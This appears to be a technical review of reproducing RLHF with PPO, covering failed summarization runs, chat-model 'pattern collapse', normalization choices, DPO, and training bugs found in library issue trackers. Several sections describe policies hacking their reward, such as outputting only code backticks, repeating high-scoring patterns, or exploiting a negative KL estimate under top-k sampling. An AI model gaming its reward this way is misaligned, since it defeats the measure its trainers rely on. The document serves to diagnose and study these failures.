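The test was hard because the validation set included 241 different pairings of the systems that wrote the summaries, while the training set had only 47. On one batch of comparisons, the 1B reward models were right 50.8% of the time, no better than chance, while the 6.9B models were right 65.3% of the time. A policy trained against a less accurate reward model has more mistakes to exploit, so it makes sense that the smallest models were the ones that failed.

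The 1B models' agreement with GPT-3.5 looks even worse, but the figure is hard to trust. At 40%, it is below chance, so the models would have had to disagree with GPT-3.5 on most pairs while still agreeing with people more often than not. They would also have had to disagree with the 6.9B models on more than a third of the pairs, although both learned from the same human comparisons. That is possible, but the comparison with GPT-3.5 could also contain a mistake, such as a reversed label in one of the seeds.

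A later run gives another reason for doubt. Hugging Face tested the PPO code in its library by training a new policy for a million episodes, using a 1B SFT model and a 1B reward model from Huang and colleagues' project. GPT-4o mini, a newer judge, preferred this policy's summaries to the human ones 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the SFT model's. If the reward model's preferences were the opposite of GPT's, training should have lowered that rate. The two judges are different models, and the reward model may have come from one of the better seeds, but the result at least shows that PPO can work with a 1B reward model from this project.

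A weak reward model also can't explain why only two of the four seeds failed. The four 1B reward models were almost equally accurate on Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points between seeds. They differed more on news articles, which none of them had trained on, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, compared with 0.3 for the 6.9B models. So reward models with similar accuracy on familiar text may make different errors on unfamiliar text, and a policy with a KL divergence of 85 is writing very unfamiliar text. This would fit the pattern of failures, but testing it would require training several policies against each reward model. In this experiment the seed changed at every stage, so a bad result could have started with the SFT model, the reward model or PPO.

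The scale of the rewards is a less likely cause. The 6.9B models had the most spread-out scores, and therefore the weakest KL penalty, but had no reported failures.

### CarperAI's earlier attempt

CarperAI, a group that built open-source tools for RLHF, had tried to recreate the same OpenAI experiment a year earlier with its training library trlX. Its early 2023 tutorial, *Implementing RLHF*, published by Weights & Biases, used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, for every part of the pipeline. The reward rose during PPO, but the ROUGE score, which measures word overlap, fell below the SFT model's.

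CarperAI argued that the fall in ROUGE wasn't a concern, because ROUGE doesn't capture what people prefer and OpenAI had seen the same thing. That's fair, but an over-optimized policy would also produce rising reward and falling ROUGE. For example, a policy that raised its reward by dropping the spaces from every summary would have almost no overlap with human wording. The tutorial prints some summaries for readers to compare, but doesn't report how often people or another model preferred them. Its charts show a single PPO run, so it can't be counted as a success or a failure.

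The tutorial gives only general advice about instability. It describes reinforcement learning dynamics as "finicky" and says that training is noisy, especially at the start, which can lead the policy to produce text that the reward model can't score reliably. Besides using a KL penalty, CarperAI subtracted the score of the human summary of the same post from each reward. If the policy's summary scores 2.1 and the human one 1.6, the reward is 0.5. This corrects for some posts getting higher scores than others, whereas Huang and colleagues subtracted the same average from every score. CarperAI initialized the value model from the SFT model instead of the reward model, so at the start of training it couldn't yet predict how summaries would score.

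The tutorial's reward model code may contain a silent error. For each pair of summaries, the code reads both scores at the position just before the longer summary ends. In the longer summary, this position holds the last word. In the shorter one, it holds an end marker or padding, which share the same token. The model can use that token to distinguish the shorter summary from the longer one, so it might learn to score length instead of quality. It is unclear whether this happened, since the tutorial reports the reward model's overall accuracy but doesn't break it down by length.

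A second report on the same task, Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, describes training only eight of the policy's layers and freezing the rest. Freezing saves memory, because the policy and the SFT model can share the frozen layers, and it probably also limits how far the policy can drift. One panel in the report draws on 1,135 runs. That number may include every run in the project, even tests that lasted a few seconds, but it gives some idea of how much work can lie behind a tutorial with one chart per stage.

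### Later runs with the same pipeline

Hugging Face's success with the 1B models comes closest to repeating the runs that failed, but it is only one run. The model card for *ppo_tldr*, which appears to be the same policy, lists a seed of 42, the same learning rate and batch size that Huang and colleagues used, and an Adam epsilon of 10⁻⁸. The policy turned out well even though that epsilon is a thousand times smaller than the one in the 2024 runs, which allows larger early steps. Hugging Face ran the experiment to show that its code worked. If the first attempt had produced text without spaces, the developers would presumably have looked for a bug and tried again, so its published success is weak evidence about how often such runs succeed.

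Researchers who propose new training methods often use PPO on this task as a baseline. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) did so with Pythia 1B and the default settings of Hugging Face's library. It first compares PPO with the new method using "representative training curves", and then varies the strength of the KL penalty. Representative curves leave out the unusual runs, which are the ones that matter for a failure rate. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) reports results across three seeds, including for a PPO baseline, but it uses Pythia 2.8B, a size at which Huang and colleagues hadn't reported any failures either.

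The most informative follow-up is *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026). Noukhovitch had worked on the 2024 reproduction, and the new group reused its code and settings for the SFT and reward models. For the last stage, they replaced PPO with a variant of GRPO, a newer algorithm that scores several summaries of the same post and compares each with their average, so it doesn't need a value model. A large "gold" reward model replaced human labelers, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, and also scored the final summaries.

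The 1B policy did well in this setup. The gold model preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 62.2% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the SFT model. At 2.8B the figures were 68.5% and 25.6%. So a 1B policy can train successfully, but too much had changed to say what fixed the earlier problem. The reward models had three times as many comparisons to learn from, the labels came from one consistent judge instead of many people, and the algorithm was different. The group also tried six values of β between 0.03 and 0.08 for the 1B policy and reported the best, which would have excluded any value that led to run-together words.

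The 17.8% also shows that a failure threshold set with one judge may not hold for another. In 2024, a preference rate below 20% indicated a ruined policy. With a stricter judge, an ordinary SFT model of the same size falls below 20% before reinforcement learning starts.

Ackermann and colleagues repeated a full pipeline with three seeds, but only on a different task, AlpacaFarm, where a model follows general instructions. They used Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 at 1.5 billion parameters, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. With a KL penalty, the three policies won 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% of comparisons with reference answers. With the researchers' own method, which steers training away from regions where small changes to the model cause large changes in reward, the policies won 28.3%, 29.2% and 40.2%. Win rates differed by 12 or 13 points between the best and worst seeds, but by only 2 or 3 between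 the two methods. The seed with the highest win rates also had the most accurate reward model, which supports the idea that failures in this pipeline often begin in the second stage, when the reward model is trained.

None of the three seeds ended in a reported failure like those of 2024, but Ackermann and colleagues stopped each run early, based on its win rate during training. This is good practice, but it makes over-optimization much less likely to show up in the results. They had also screened out some bad reward models beforehand. Their 0.5B and 1.5B reward models weren't accurate enough to use after training on about 43,000 comparisons, so they doubled the data and trained them again. Huang and colleagues used their weak 1B reward models and got two failed policies. Ackermann and colleagues caught a similar problem one stage earlier, so it never led to a failed PPO or GRPO run that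 could be counted.

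## Training chat models with PPO: accounts of unstable runs

Most outside teams that tried RLHF in 2023 wanted a chat model, which is harder to train and to judge than a summarizer. The answers are longer, and a good reply to someone who wants a recipe has little in common with a good reply to someone who wants help with a scam. These teams usually started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA language model. Several of them described PPO as unstable, and later papers cite them for that claim. But some of the same teams also trained a policy that people or GPT-4 preferred to the SFT model.

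### Pattern collapse

The fullest account is *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), by Zheng, Dou and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance. They tested which of the many adjustments programmers make to PPO keep a chat run stable, using a Chinese 7B model that they had fine-tuned on a million instruction examples. Hired annotators compared pairs of answers for the reward model, and PPO then used 28,000 prompts, of which 8,000 tested whether the model avoided harmful answers.

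The first sign of trouble came from the reward models. Their accuracy improved little after step 200 of 1,000, but PPO did poorly with the step-200 version. Two reward models can therefore agree with people about equally often but differ in how well they work with PPO. This may also help explain why only two of the four policies failed in the summarization reproduction, even though their 1B reward models had nearly the same accuracy.

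With a plain version of PPO, the reward rose and the training losses converged smoothly, but people and GPT-4 didn't judge the answers to be getting better. The policy had learned patterns that earned unusually high scores and repeated them across answers. Zheng and colleagues called this "pattern collapse". It is a form of over-optimization, and whether it also counts as collapse in the ordinary sense depends on how useless the answers had become.

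The reward keeps rising in any over-optimized run. A policy that keeps using the same pattern probably also makes the scores easier for the value model to predict. That would explain the smooth losses, because the value model's loss measures how accurately it predicts the scores.

Three other measurements did change when the policy went wrong. Its KL divergence from the SFT model rose, its answers got longer, and its perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the text it writes. For an answer of T tokens it is

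$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

where y_t is the token at position t and y_{<t} is everything before it. If the policy gives every token it writes a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2. At 90% it is 1.1. A policy with a stock pattern is nearly certain of its next word, so its perplexity is low. All three measurements come from text and probabilities that the program already has, so a team can plot them without paying for human judgements.

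The spread of reward scores also changed, from stable early in training to long-tailed after the collapse, with a few answers scoring far above the rest. An average can hide this change. For example, if 95 of 100 answers score 1 and five score 9, the average is only 1.4, which looks like ordinary progress.

These signs are less clear-cut while a run's outcome is still unknown. Zheng and colleagues picked them by comparing good policies with bad ones after the fact, and they give no threshold at which a team should stop. Early in training, length and perplexity also changed in much the same way in all their runs, including those that stayed stable.

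### Which changes to PPO helped

The KL penalty made the biggest difference. With a coefficient of 0.05, the policy improved while its KL divergence stayed close to zero, and training could go on much longer. Anthropic had used a coefficient of 0.001 in its chat experiments and found little effect. In experiments with a gold reward model, Gao and colleagues had found that a penalty acts much like stopping early. This is consistent with the longer training, because a policy that moves slowly can get through a fixed number of steps without reaching the point where its answers get worse. Zheng and colleagues also found that weaker penalties led to higher rewards and more drift.

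Clipping the rewards helped for a time. The program converts each score into standard deviations from the average and cuts it off at a limit. With a limit of 0.3, an answer three standard deviations above average gets the same reward as one 0.3 above. An answer that uses an exploit can't get a higher reward than a fairly good answer, but it can still get the maximum every time. KL divergence and the other warning signs kept rising in this run, and the team expected the run to collapse if training continued.

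The results for reward scaling, which divides the scores by a running standard deviation without clipping them, are hard to interpret. According to the paper's main text, PPO behaved the same with and without scaling, but a figure caption lists it among the changes that made training more stable.

Some changes needed careful tuning or made the final policy worse. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for staying unpredictable, which should discourage stock patterns. It stabilized training at one value of the bonus's clipping threshold, but the experiments failed when the team changed that threshold by 10%. The team also calculated PPO's ratio against the SFT model instead of the policy's recent version. Combined with a KL penalty, this made training steadier but the final policy worse.

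Changing the clipping limit on PPO's ratio had little effect, although PPO is best known for clipping. The limit on the overall size of the gradient didn't matter much either. Skipping supervised fine-tuning was a clear failure, and the model lost much of its ability to write normal language.

### PPO-max

Zheng and colleagues combined the most effective options into a recipe they called PPO-max. It normalizes and clips the rewards, subtracts a KL penalty, and trains the value model for a while before updating the policy. It also clips the gradients and the value model's loss, and updates only on recently generated answers. A run with this recipe stayed stable for 10,000 steps.

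The resulting policies were better than the SFT models, especially at avoiding harmful answers. On English prompts that tested harmlessness, annotators preferred the PPO-max policy 62% of the time and the SFT model 5% of the time, and called the rest ties. On ordinary requests, the policy won 44% to 30%. The policies still trailed ChatGPT in the evaluation, although the introduction describes their performance as comparable. With GPT-4 as the judge, the English model lost 24% of its harmlessness comparisons with ChatGPT, down from 45% before PPO, and the Chinese model lost 29%, down from 37%. Scores on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, also fell after PPO, though mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates made the drop smaller.

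Zheng and colleagues don't report which seeds they used or how many runs failed, so we can't tell whether plain PPO collapsed every time or only in the run they plotted. Small differences between settings could be due to chance. They also stopped many experiments once they had seen enough to compare methods, so a setting that looks stable might have failed later. The introduction mentions 13B models, but the collapse experiments used a 7B model, and they say they hadn't yet investigated the effect of model size.

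The collapsed run, like the two failed 1B summarization policies, shows that training curves can look healthy while the answers get worse. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) presented this work again at a workshop, in *Delve into PPO*, so it counts as only one published report of unstable PPO.

### A policy that peaked early

At about the same time, a group at Stanford and the University of Toronto got PPO to work well on a model of the same size. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 instructions and trained a reward model on 10,000 human comparisons. On 805 new instructions, crowdworkers preferred the PPO policy's answers to those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model, 55% of the time, compared with 44% for the SFT model's answers. Part of that gain may come from length, because PPO made the answers much longer and the crowdworkers tended to like long answers.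 Longer answers alone are therefore a poor sign that a run is failing, since they also appear in runs that people judge a success.

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, trained LLaMA 7B on similar data with two graphics cards instead of the usual eight. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains small added layers, here equal to 0.2% of its parameters. They also reported better performance, so PPO worked for outsiders with modest equipment.

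In the AlpacaFarm experiments, the policy's win rate rose and then fell, as Gao and colleagues' gold-score curve would predict. Training lasted 390 steps, but performance usually peaked very early. In the simulated version of the experiment, where language models replaced the crowdworkers, the best policy came from step 40. Evaluating only the final policies would have made PPO look worse.

How soon this happens depends on the labels. Dubois and colleagues saw the win rate fall when people supplied the labels, and also when the labels came from a mix of simulated annotators whose choices the researchers flipped at random 25% of the time. They saw no decline when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied all the labels. They suspected that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which leaves the policy more errors to exploit. This may also be why Ackermann and colleagues had no trouble with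 their 1B summarization policy, since a single reward model had labelled all their data.

The same experiments include a stable run that didn't improve the model. Training on the noisy simulated labels raised the win rate from 37% to 47% according to simulated judges, but people preferred the resulting policy only 43% of the time, no better than the 44% for the SFT model. A team that relied only on the simulated judges would have counted this run as a success.

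### Disagreements about normalization

Dubois and colleagues mention some instability, which they traced to how advantages were normalized. PPO programs often normalize advantages, as OpenAI's 2019 code did by whitening them. Existing programs did this separately for each minibatch, the small group of answers used for one update. This made training unstable when the minibatches were small, so they normalized over the whole batch instead.

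A simplified example with two advantages shows why the size matters. Normalization turns 1 and 3 into −1 and +1, but it does the same to 0.01 and 0.03, so a trivial difference gets as large an update as an important one. A whole batch usually contains some large differences, so the trivial ones stay small after normalization.

Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, ran into a related problem late in PPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model. They first normalized the rewards with running averages, as Zheng and colleagues had recommended, but training "often diverged suddenly". Normalizing the advantages within each batch worked much better, and training stayed stable for a long time.

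But the model then deteriorated gradually. Kutalev and Markoff explain that once the scores stop improving, the remaining differences between answers are mostly noise. Normalization scales the noise up, so the updates stay as large as before but no longer have a useful direction. They therefore stopped training when scores on standard tests of knowledge, math and coding began to fall. The final policy was better than the SFT model on some kinds of task and worse on others.

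The reward model may have caused some of this trouble. Kutalev and Markoff had trained it on answers from other language models, and it was bad at judging their own model's answers. When people preferred the shorter of two summaries, it scored the shorter one higher only 34% of the time. The sudden divergence shows that a recipe that worked for Zheng and colleagues could fail for another team, but it doesn't prove that reward normalization is a bad idea.

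In *OpenRLHF*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) present a software library that uses eleven measures to stabilize PPO, including both kinds of normalization, a KL penalty and a lower learning rate for the policy than for the value model. They trained a 7B model successfully with this library, but because they used all eleven measures together, we can't tell which were necessary.

| | Normalizing rewards | Normalizing advantages | Starting the value model |
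|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Part of PPO-max, with clipping | Similar effect to clipping rewards | Reward model or SFT model gave similar results; training it first helped |
| Dubois and colleagues | – | Unstable with small minibatches, so done over the whole batch | Reward model worked much better than SFT model |
| Kutalev and Markoff | Often diverged | Worked much better, but the model deteriorated late | – |
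| Hu and colleagues | Used | Used, over all graphics cards together | Reward model, with the policy frozen at first |

The teams may disagree about the value model because they trained for different lengths of time. Zheng and colleagues found that both starting points eventually led to similar results. Dubois and colleagues wanted their runs to finish quickly, so a slow start would have been a bigger problem for them.

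### "Failed runs" without a number

Of these teams, Hugging Face's StackLLaMA team probably came closest to admitting frequent failure. In *StackLLaMa*, Beeching, Belkada and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B to answer questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They used the votes on each answer in place of labelers' comparisons (Hugging Face, *Using LLaMA models with TRL*). The team trained the reward model on 100,000 pairs of answers and used LoRA throughout to save memory.

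According to *StackLlama*, the guide that accompanied the model, the final version came from "many experiments, failed runs and hyper-parameter sweeps". In one kind of failure, the reward suddenly jumped, and the policy's answers then consisted mostly of the three backticks that mark the start of a code block. The reward model had learned that answers with code usually got more votes, so it gave the backticks high scores even when there was no code between them.

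The guide also says the team saw this problem "fairly rarely". The two remarks are compatible, because runs can fail for other reasons, including crashes and badly chosen learning rates. Neither remark gives a failure rate, since the guide doesn't put a number on "many" or give the total number of runs.

The first remark has nevertheless had some influence. Zheng and colleagues write in their introduction that reinforcement learning for language models often results in "repeated failure", citing StackLLaMA. Kutalev and Markoff in turn cite Zheng and colleagues on the instability of PPO. Both later teams had trouble of their own, so their experiments are separate evidence, but counting all three papers' general statements that PPO is unstable would count some of the same evidence twice.

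Cost was becoming a weaker reason not to repeat training runs. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) presented software from Microsoft that copied the three stages of InstructGPT and ran them much faster than earlier libraries. It estimated that the reinforcement learning stage for a 13B model would take nine hours and cost $290. Running that stage with five seeds would have cost about $1,450, plus the cost of repeated human evaluations.

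Their timings provide little evidence of stability, because a run can finish on schedule whether or not the model's answers improve. The benchmark covers about 132,000 prompts in batches of 1,024, or roughly 129 batches. The team also printed a sample conversation to illustrate the models' quality, but it could come from the best of many runs.

### PPO and direct preference optimization

By the end of 2023, teams that found PPO too troublesome had a simpler alternative in direct preference optimization (DPO). It comes from a mathematical shortcut. For the objective R = r − β·KL, the best possible policy is

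$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. With the policy in training in place of π*, the loss becomes

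$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO minimizes this loss directly on the human comparisons. It needs no separate reward model or value model, and the policy doesn't have to generate answers during training. This removes several causes of failure in PPO runs, including the loop in which a policy finds a high-scoring pattern and then produces more of it. But DPO can still over-optimize, and its policies can get worse as they move further from the SFT model.

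DPO did not easily beat PPO in the comparisons that these chat projects published, as it should have if outsiders' PPO runs usually failed. Dubois and colleagues measured a 46.8% win rate for both methods with their simulated judges. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each method with the SFT model on 160 prompts. PPO won 63.5% of the comparisons and DPO 60.1%, each with a standard error of 3.8 points. Both methods were clearly better than the SFT model, but the gap between them could easily be due to chance. PPO's answers were also 12% longer, which may have raised its win rate.

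Kutalev and Markoff had more success with DPO. On their original preference data, it won 57% of comparisons with the SFT model but got worse at some kinds of task, much as PPO had. They then kept only examples whose answers had low perplexity under their own model, meaning it could plausibly have written them. With this data DPO won 64%, and only two of the ten kinds of task got slightly worse. Training on only about 11,000 comparisons of the model's own answers also gave 64%, and no kind of task got worse. They don't report trying PPO with the improved data, so the better results may be due to the data, which often makes a bigger difference than the choice of algorithm.

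Several teams with modest budgets used PPO to train a policy that was better than their SFT model, which is good evidence against the idea that PPO rarely works outside the big labs. These results don't show how many attempts it took. Dubois and colleagues tuned their settings partly for stability, and a comparison of two finished methods leaves out the runs that a team abandoned.

### What open projects use now

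The typical open recipe has changed since these projects. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, which uses Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI as an example, describes three stages after pretraining. The first is still supervised fine-tuning. The second is preference tuning with a contrastive loss, such as DPO's, which compares a better answer with a worse one. The third is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is right, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a math problem.

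PPO against a learned reward model is no longer central to this recipe, so the accounts from 2023 are mostly of historical interest to open projects. A program that checks math answers won't give a high score to a row of backticks. The policy can still learn to pass the check without solving the problem properly, but the errors it can exploit differ from those in a learned reward model.

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* includes a public log of a run that trained the 7B model from OLMo 2, Ai2's fully open family, with GRPO and verifiable rewards but no supervised fine-tuning. The reward climbed over about a million episodes. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had tried PPO without supervised fine-tuning and ruined their model's language. The two experiments used different rewards, algorithms and starting models, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results. The lecture uses the OLMo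 2 run to illustrate what training curves look like, so it isn't a fair sample of how often such runs succeed. The advice on monitoring is much the same as in 2023. People who train these models still watch the KL curve, and a very large value usually means that the code has a bug or the model is broken.

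## Reading the issue trackers of open-source libraries

Most people whose training run goes wrong never write a paper about it. Many instead ask for help on a forum or in the issue tracker of the library they used, and the conversation stays public for years. A report may contain only a copied warning message, but some threads end with a developer finding the faulty line of code, which is more informative than a paper's bare statement that PPO is unstable.

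An issue tracker is a public list of problems and requests kept alongside a program's source code. Anyone can open an issue to describe what went wrong, or reply to an existing one. The maintainers can label the issue as a bug, link it to the change that fixed it, and close it. GitHub, which hosts most of these libraries, numbers issues and proposed code changes, called pull requests, in a single sequence.

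Much of an issue tracker is unrelated to failed training. *trl metrics*, an export of the tracker for Hugging Face's TRL library up to July 2025, contains about 11,800 comments. Of the first 60, twelve are automatic notices that a documentation preview is ready. Others are about code style or a tool for labelling issues.

Two of the 60 bear on whether training works. In one, a user with the same problem as an earlier poster writes that PPO runs well with version 0.34.2 of Accelerate, a library that spreads training over several graphics cards. In the other, a maintainer finds that results get markedly worse when the model generating the answers uses 16-bit numbers, and switches it to 32-bit. A keyword search for "collapse" or "unstable" would miss both comments.

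### Reading a report of an unstable run

A report is good evidence if it gives the symptom, the library versions and the settings, and if someone later finds a cause and confirms that removing it fixes the problem. *Unstable PPO training*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, falls well short of that standard. A user was training Google's Gemma 2B to answer questions about a passage, with a reward from another model that judged whether a text answered a question. TRL warned that the average ratio ρ in a batch was 2,373,949,488,889,856, above the threshold of 10 for skipping the batch. A second warning gave a KL divergence of −5,529.82. Soon the program could no longer generate text.

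A token's new probability can't exceed 1, so for the average ratio to reach 2.4 × 10¹⁵, at least one token must have had an old probability below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. A policy would practically never choose such a token, so either the arithmetic had failed or the program was scoring text that the policy hadn't freely chosen, such as padding. An overly large PPO step is a less likely explanation for the first absurd ratio.

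The issue doesn't give the TRL version, the learning rate or a full list of generation settings. The user had removed the step that kept the reward between 0 and 1, which may have made the updates larger. They tried a different number format, an explicit end-of-text token and a minimum answer length, and wrote that a lower learning rate "just delays the inevitable". The minimum length may have made things worse, because it is a known cause of negative KL. Nobody replied to the issue. The thread is good evidence that this setup kept failing for one person, but it doesn't show whether PPO would have worked with better settings.

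The missing version matters because TRL has changed so much that complaints about its PPO from 2023 and from today are about different programs. Lambert notes that version 0.11.4 still had the controller that adjusted β during training, but the developers deleted it when they rewrote the library. Hugging Face now keeps the PPO trainer in the experimental part of TRL.

### How a policy earns reward from a negative KL estimate

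Negative KL is the best-documented RLHF problem that users keep running into. It comes from a mistake in the generation settings, though it can look like bad luck with PPO. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* has an entry on it, and TRL's old PPO code printed a warning when it happened.

A KL divergence can't be negative, but TRL's estimate of it can be, because TRL adds up the log-ratio of the policy's and the SFT model's probabilities over the tokens of each answer.

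Suppose the SFT model gives two tokens 50% each and the policy gives them 60% and 40%. The first token contributes log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 and the second contributes log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. Single estimates are therefore often negative, but the policy picks the first token more often, so the average is 0.02, the true KL divergence. A batch average slightly below zero at the start of training is sampling noise.

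The average is only correct if the program draws tokens from the policy's own probabilities. If it draws them from some other distribution q, the average for each token becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)}\right] = \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}) - \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

When q = π, the last term is zero and the KL estimate can't be negative. Otherwise, the estimate is negative whenever q is closer to the SFT model than to the policy. Because the reward is r − β·KL, a negative estimate adds to the reward instead of reducing it.

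Top-k sampling is one way to get such a q. The program keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose k = 2 and the SFT model gives one token 60%, another 20%, and thousands of unlikely tokens the remaining 20%. The policy can move probability from the top two tokens to the unlikely ones, which the sampler never picks. The table shows the result if this happens at each position of a 50-token answer, with β = 0.05.

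| Policy's probabilities (first token, second token, all others) | KL estimate | Effect on reward | True KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45%, 15%, 40% | −14.4 | +0.72 | 5.2 |
| 30%, 10%, 60% | −34.7 | +1.73 | 19.1 |
| 6%, 2%, 92% | −115.1 | +5.76 | 61.0 |

The generated text is the same in every row. The first token is always three times as likely as the second, so the sampler picks it 75% of the time. In the last row, the policy has drifted far from the SFT model. A correct penalty would subtract 3 points, but the policy gains almost 6 even though its output is the same. If someone later turns off top-k sampling, this policy will produce nonsense, because 92% of its probability is on tokens that were initially unlikely.

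These numbers measure how much the policy could gain from the loophole, but not how quickly PPO would find it. Hugging Face warns that exploiting a bug like this can be much easier for the policy than learning the reward model. The KL estimate can also become so negative that the reward model's scores hardly matter. At β = 0.05, the KL estimate of −5,529.82 from the forum thread would have added 276 points to the reward.

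A minimum answer length works in a similar way. The program blocks the end marker until the answer is long enough, however likely the marker is. Suppose the SFT model gives the end marker a probability of 5% and the policy raises it to 90%. The probability left for all other tokens falls from 95% to 10%, so each token the policy is forced to write contributes log(0.10/0.95) = −2.25 to the estimate. Twenty forced tokens bring the estimate to −45 and add 2.25 points to the reward.

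The current FAQ reverses this example. It describes a policy that gives the end marker a very low probability and the other tokens very high ones. With the end marker at 0.1%, each forced token would contribute +0.05, so the policy would receive a small penalty. *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, a forum thread, quotes an older version of the entry with the correct direction. The person who started the thread didn't understand why the sampling settings mattered, and someone replied by asking which settings they meant.

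The older entry also lists padding as a cause. If the KL estimate includes the padding after short answers, the policy can lower the estimate by making the padding token less likely, which again does not change the text.

Hugging Face recommends sampling from the policy's full distribution. In TRL, this means turning on random sampling, turning off top-k, setting top-p to 1 (lower values, like top-k, exclude unlikely tokens), and setting no minimum length. Users who see negative KL with other settings can return to these and check whether it persists. The FAQ suggests an ideal KL divergence between 0 and 10.

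One of the recommended settings, however, reuses the end marker as the padding token, since many models have no padding token of their own. Huang and colleagues describe this reuse as a silent error. A user who copies the whole list could fix the negative KL but end up with a policy that never stops writing.

Bad sampling settings may not explain every case of negative KL, since PyTorch's version of Adam may also cause it. If a report of negative KL leaves out the generation settings, readers can't use it to tell the two causes apart.

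### False alarms and wrong suspects

Some reported failures are normal behavior. In *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user worried that training had stalled. GRPO compares each answer with the average for its prompt, so the advantages within a group add up to zero. By default, TRL makes one update per set of answers, and at that point every probability ratio ρ is 1. The advantages therefore cancel, and the loss equals β times the KL divergence, which starts at zero.

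The policy is still learning. When two answers have advantages of +1 and −1, the loss is zero, but the update makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. The user's log showed gradient sizes of about 0.06 to 0.12, which confirmed that the weights were changing. A maintainer had worked through the same algebra in TRL's tracker in January 2025 and concluded that GRPO "just minimizes the KL divergence". That describes the plotted loss but is wrong about what training does, so even experts' comments need checking.

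In other reports, the problem is real but the developer blames the wrong software. In *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a developer of prime-rl, a training library from Prime Intellect, reported worse rewards after upgrading vLLM, which many training libraries use to generate answers quickly. The developer suspected a change in how vLLM sampled tokens. One commenter, whose reply reads like a chatbot's, agreed that the upgrade was the likely cause, and another found that the new version did define one of its probability outputs differently.

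The developer then tested this explanation by taking the probabilities from an earlier point in the calculation, as the old version had, but the reward curve stayed just as bad. The fault turned out to be in prime-rl's own code for loading saved models, and removing the bad lines restored the rewards. Someone who read only the first half of the thread would have come away with the wrong cause. This thread is much better evidence than most because the developer could check each explanation in turn with a test that took about six minutes.

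A vLLM upgrade can also be the real cause of such a problem. *vLLM V0 to V1*, a May 2026 post by ServiceNow engineers, describes an upgrade that at first produced a clearly different reward curve, almost the same complaint as prime-rl's. The team matched the old curve after several corrections, including computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers.

Many threads end without a test like either of these. In *Significant Impact of Actor Rollout Mode (Syncvs. Async) on RL Training*, a user of verl, another popular training library, describes getting better results when vLLM handled requests asynchronously. Someone replied that small numerical differences between batches were the "likely" reason. That explanation is plausible but unchecked, so it belongs under suspected causes in a reader's notes.

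### Errors that let training continue

In the most worrying reports, training continues after something has gone wrong. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) collects several of these from the issue trackers of training libraries. In one verl issue, training continued even though the rollouts, which are records of a model's individual attempts, such as single answers, came back as empty text. Users of another library, ms-swift, found that training continued despite garbage output from a Gemma 4 model. Both cases would look like collapse to someone who saw only the final model, and that person might well blame the algorithm.

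An issue in OpenRLHF's tracker describes reward curves that diverged between vLLM 0.8.1 and 0.8.3 with the same seed. Masters and colleagues give this case a single line, with no cause or fix. Given the prime-rl thread, it seems best to treat the difference as unexplained. The cause may be a bug in vLLM, a bug in OpenRLHF that the upgrade exposed, or a mistake in the user's setup.

Another verl issue has much stronger support. During GRPO training of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the training code inserted an empty pair of thinking tags into the model's turns that had not been there when the text was generated. In conversations of around 40,000 tokens, the record of which tokens the model had written was off by tens of positions as a result, so the program updated the model partly on the wrong tokens. Six users independently reproduced the problem, and discussions in Qwen's repositories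 confirmed its source.

Masters and colleagues also audited the code of 50 repositories for training and evaluating models, including TRL, verl and OpenRLHF. None of them reports the number of failed or skipped rollouts next to the main score. Eleven let serious failures change the score without notice. Thirty-one drop failures without a visible count, and nine log them somewhere else. (These add up to 51 because the audit lists one repository twice.)

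Such a failure can affect training as well as the score. Prime Intellect's verifiers library gives an answer zero reward if the grading code crashes. Suppose a model writes four correct answers to a math problem and the grader crashes on the last one. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Subtracting their average, 0.75, gives the first three answers an advantage of +0.25 and the last −0.75, so the update discourages a correct answer. If the grader had worked, all four advantages would have been zero.

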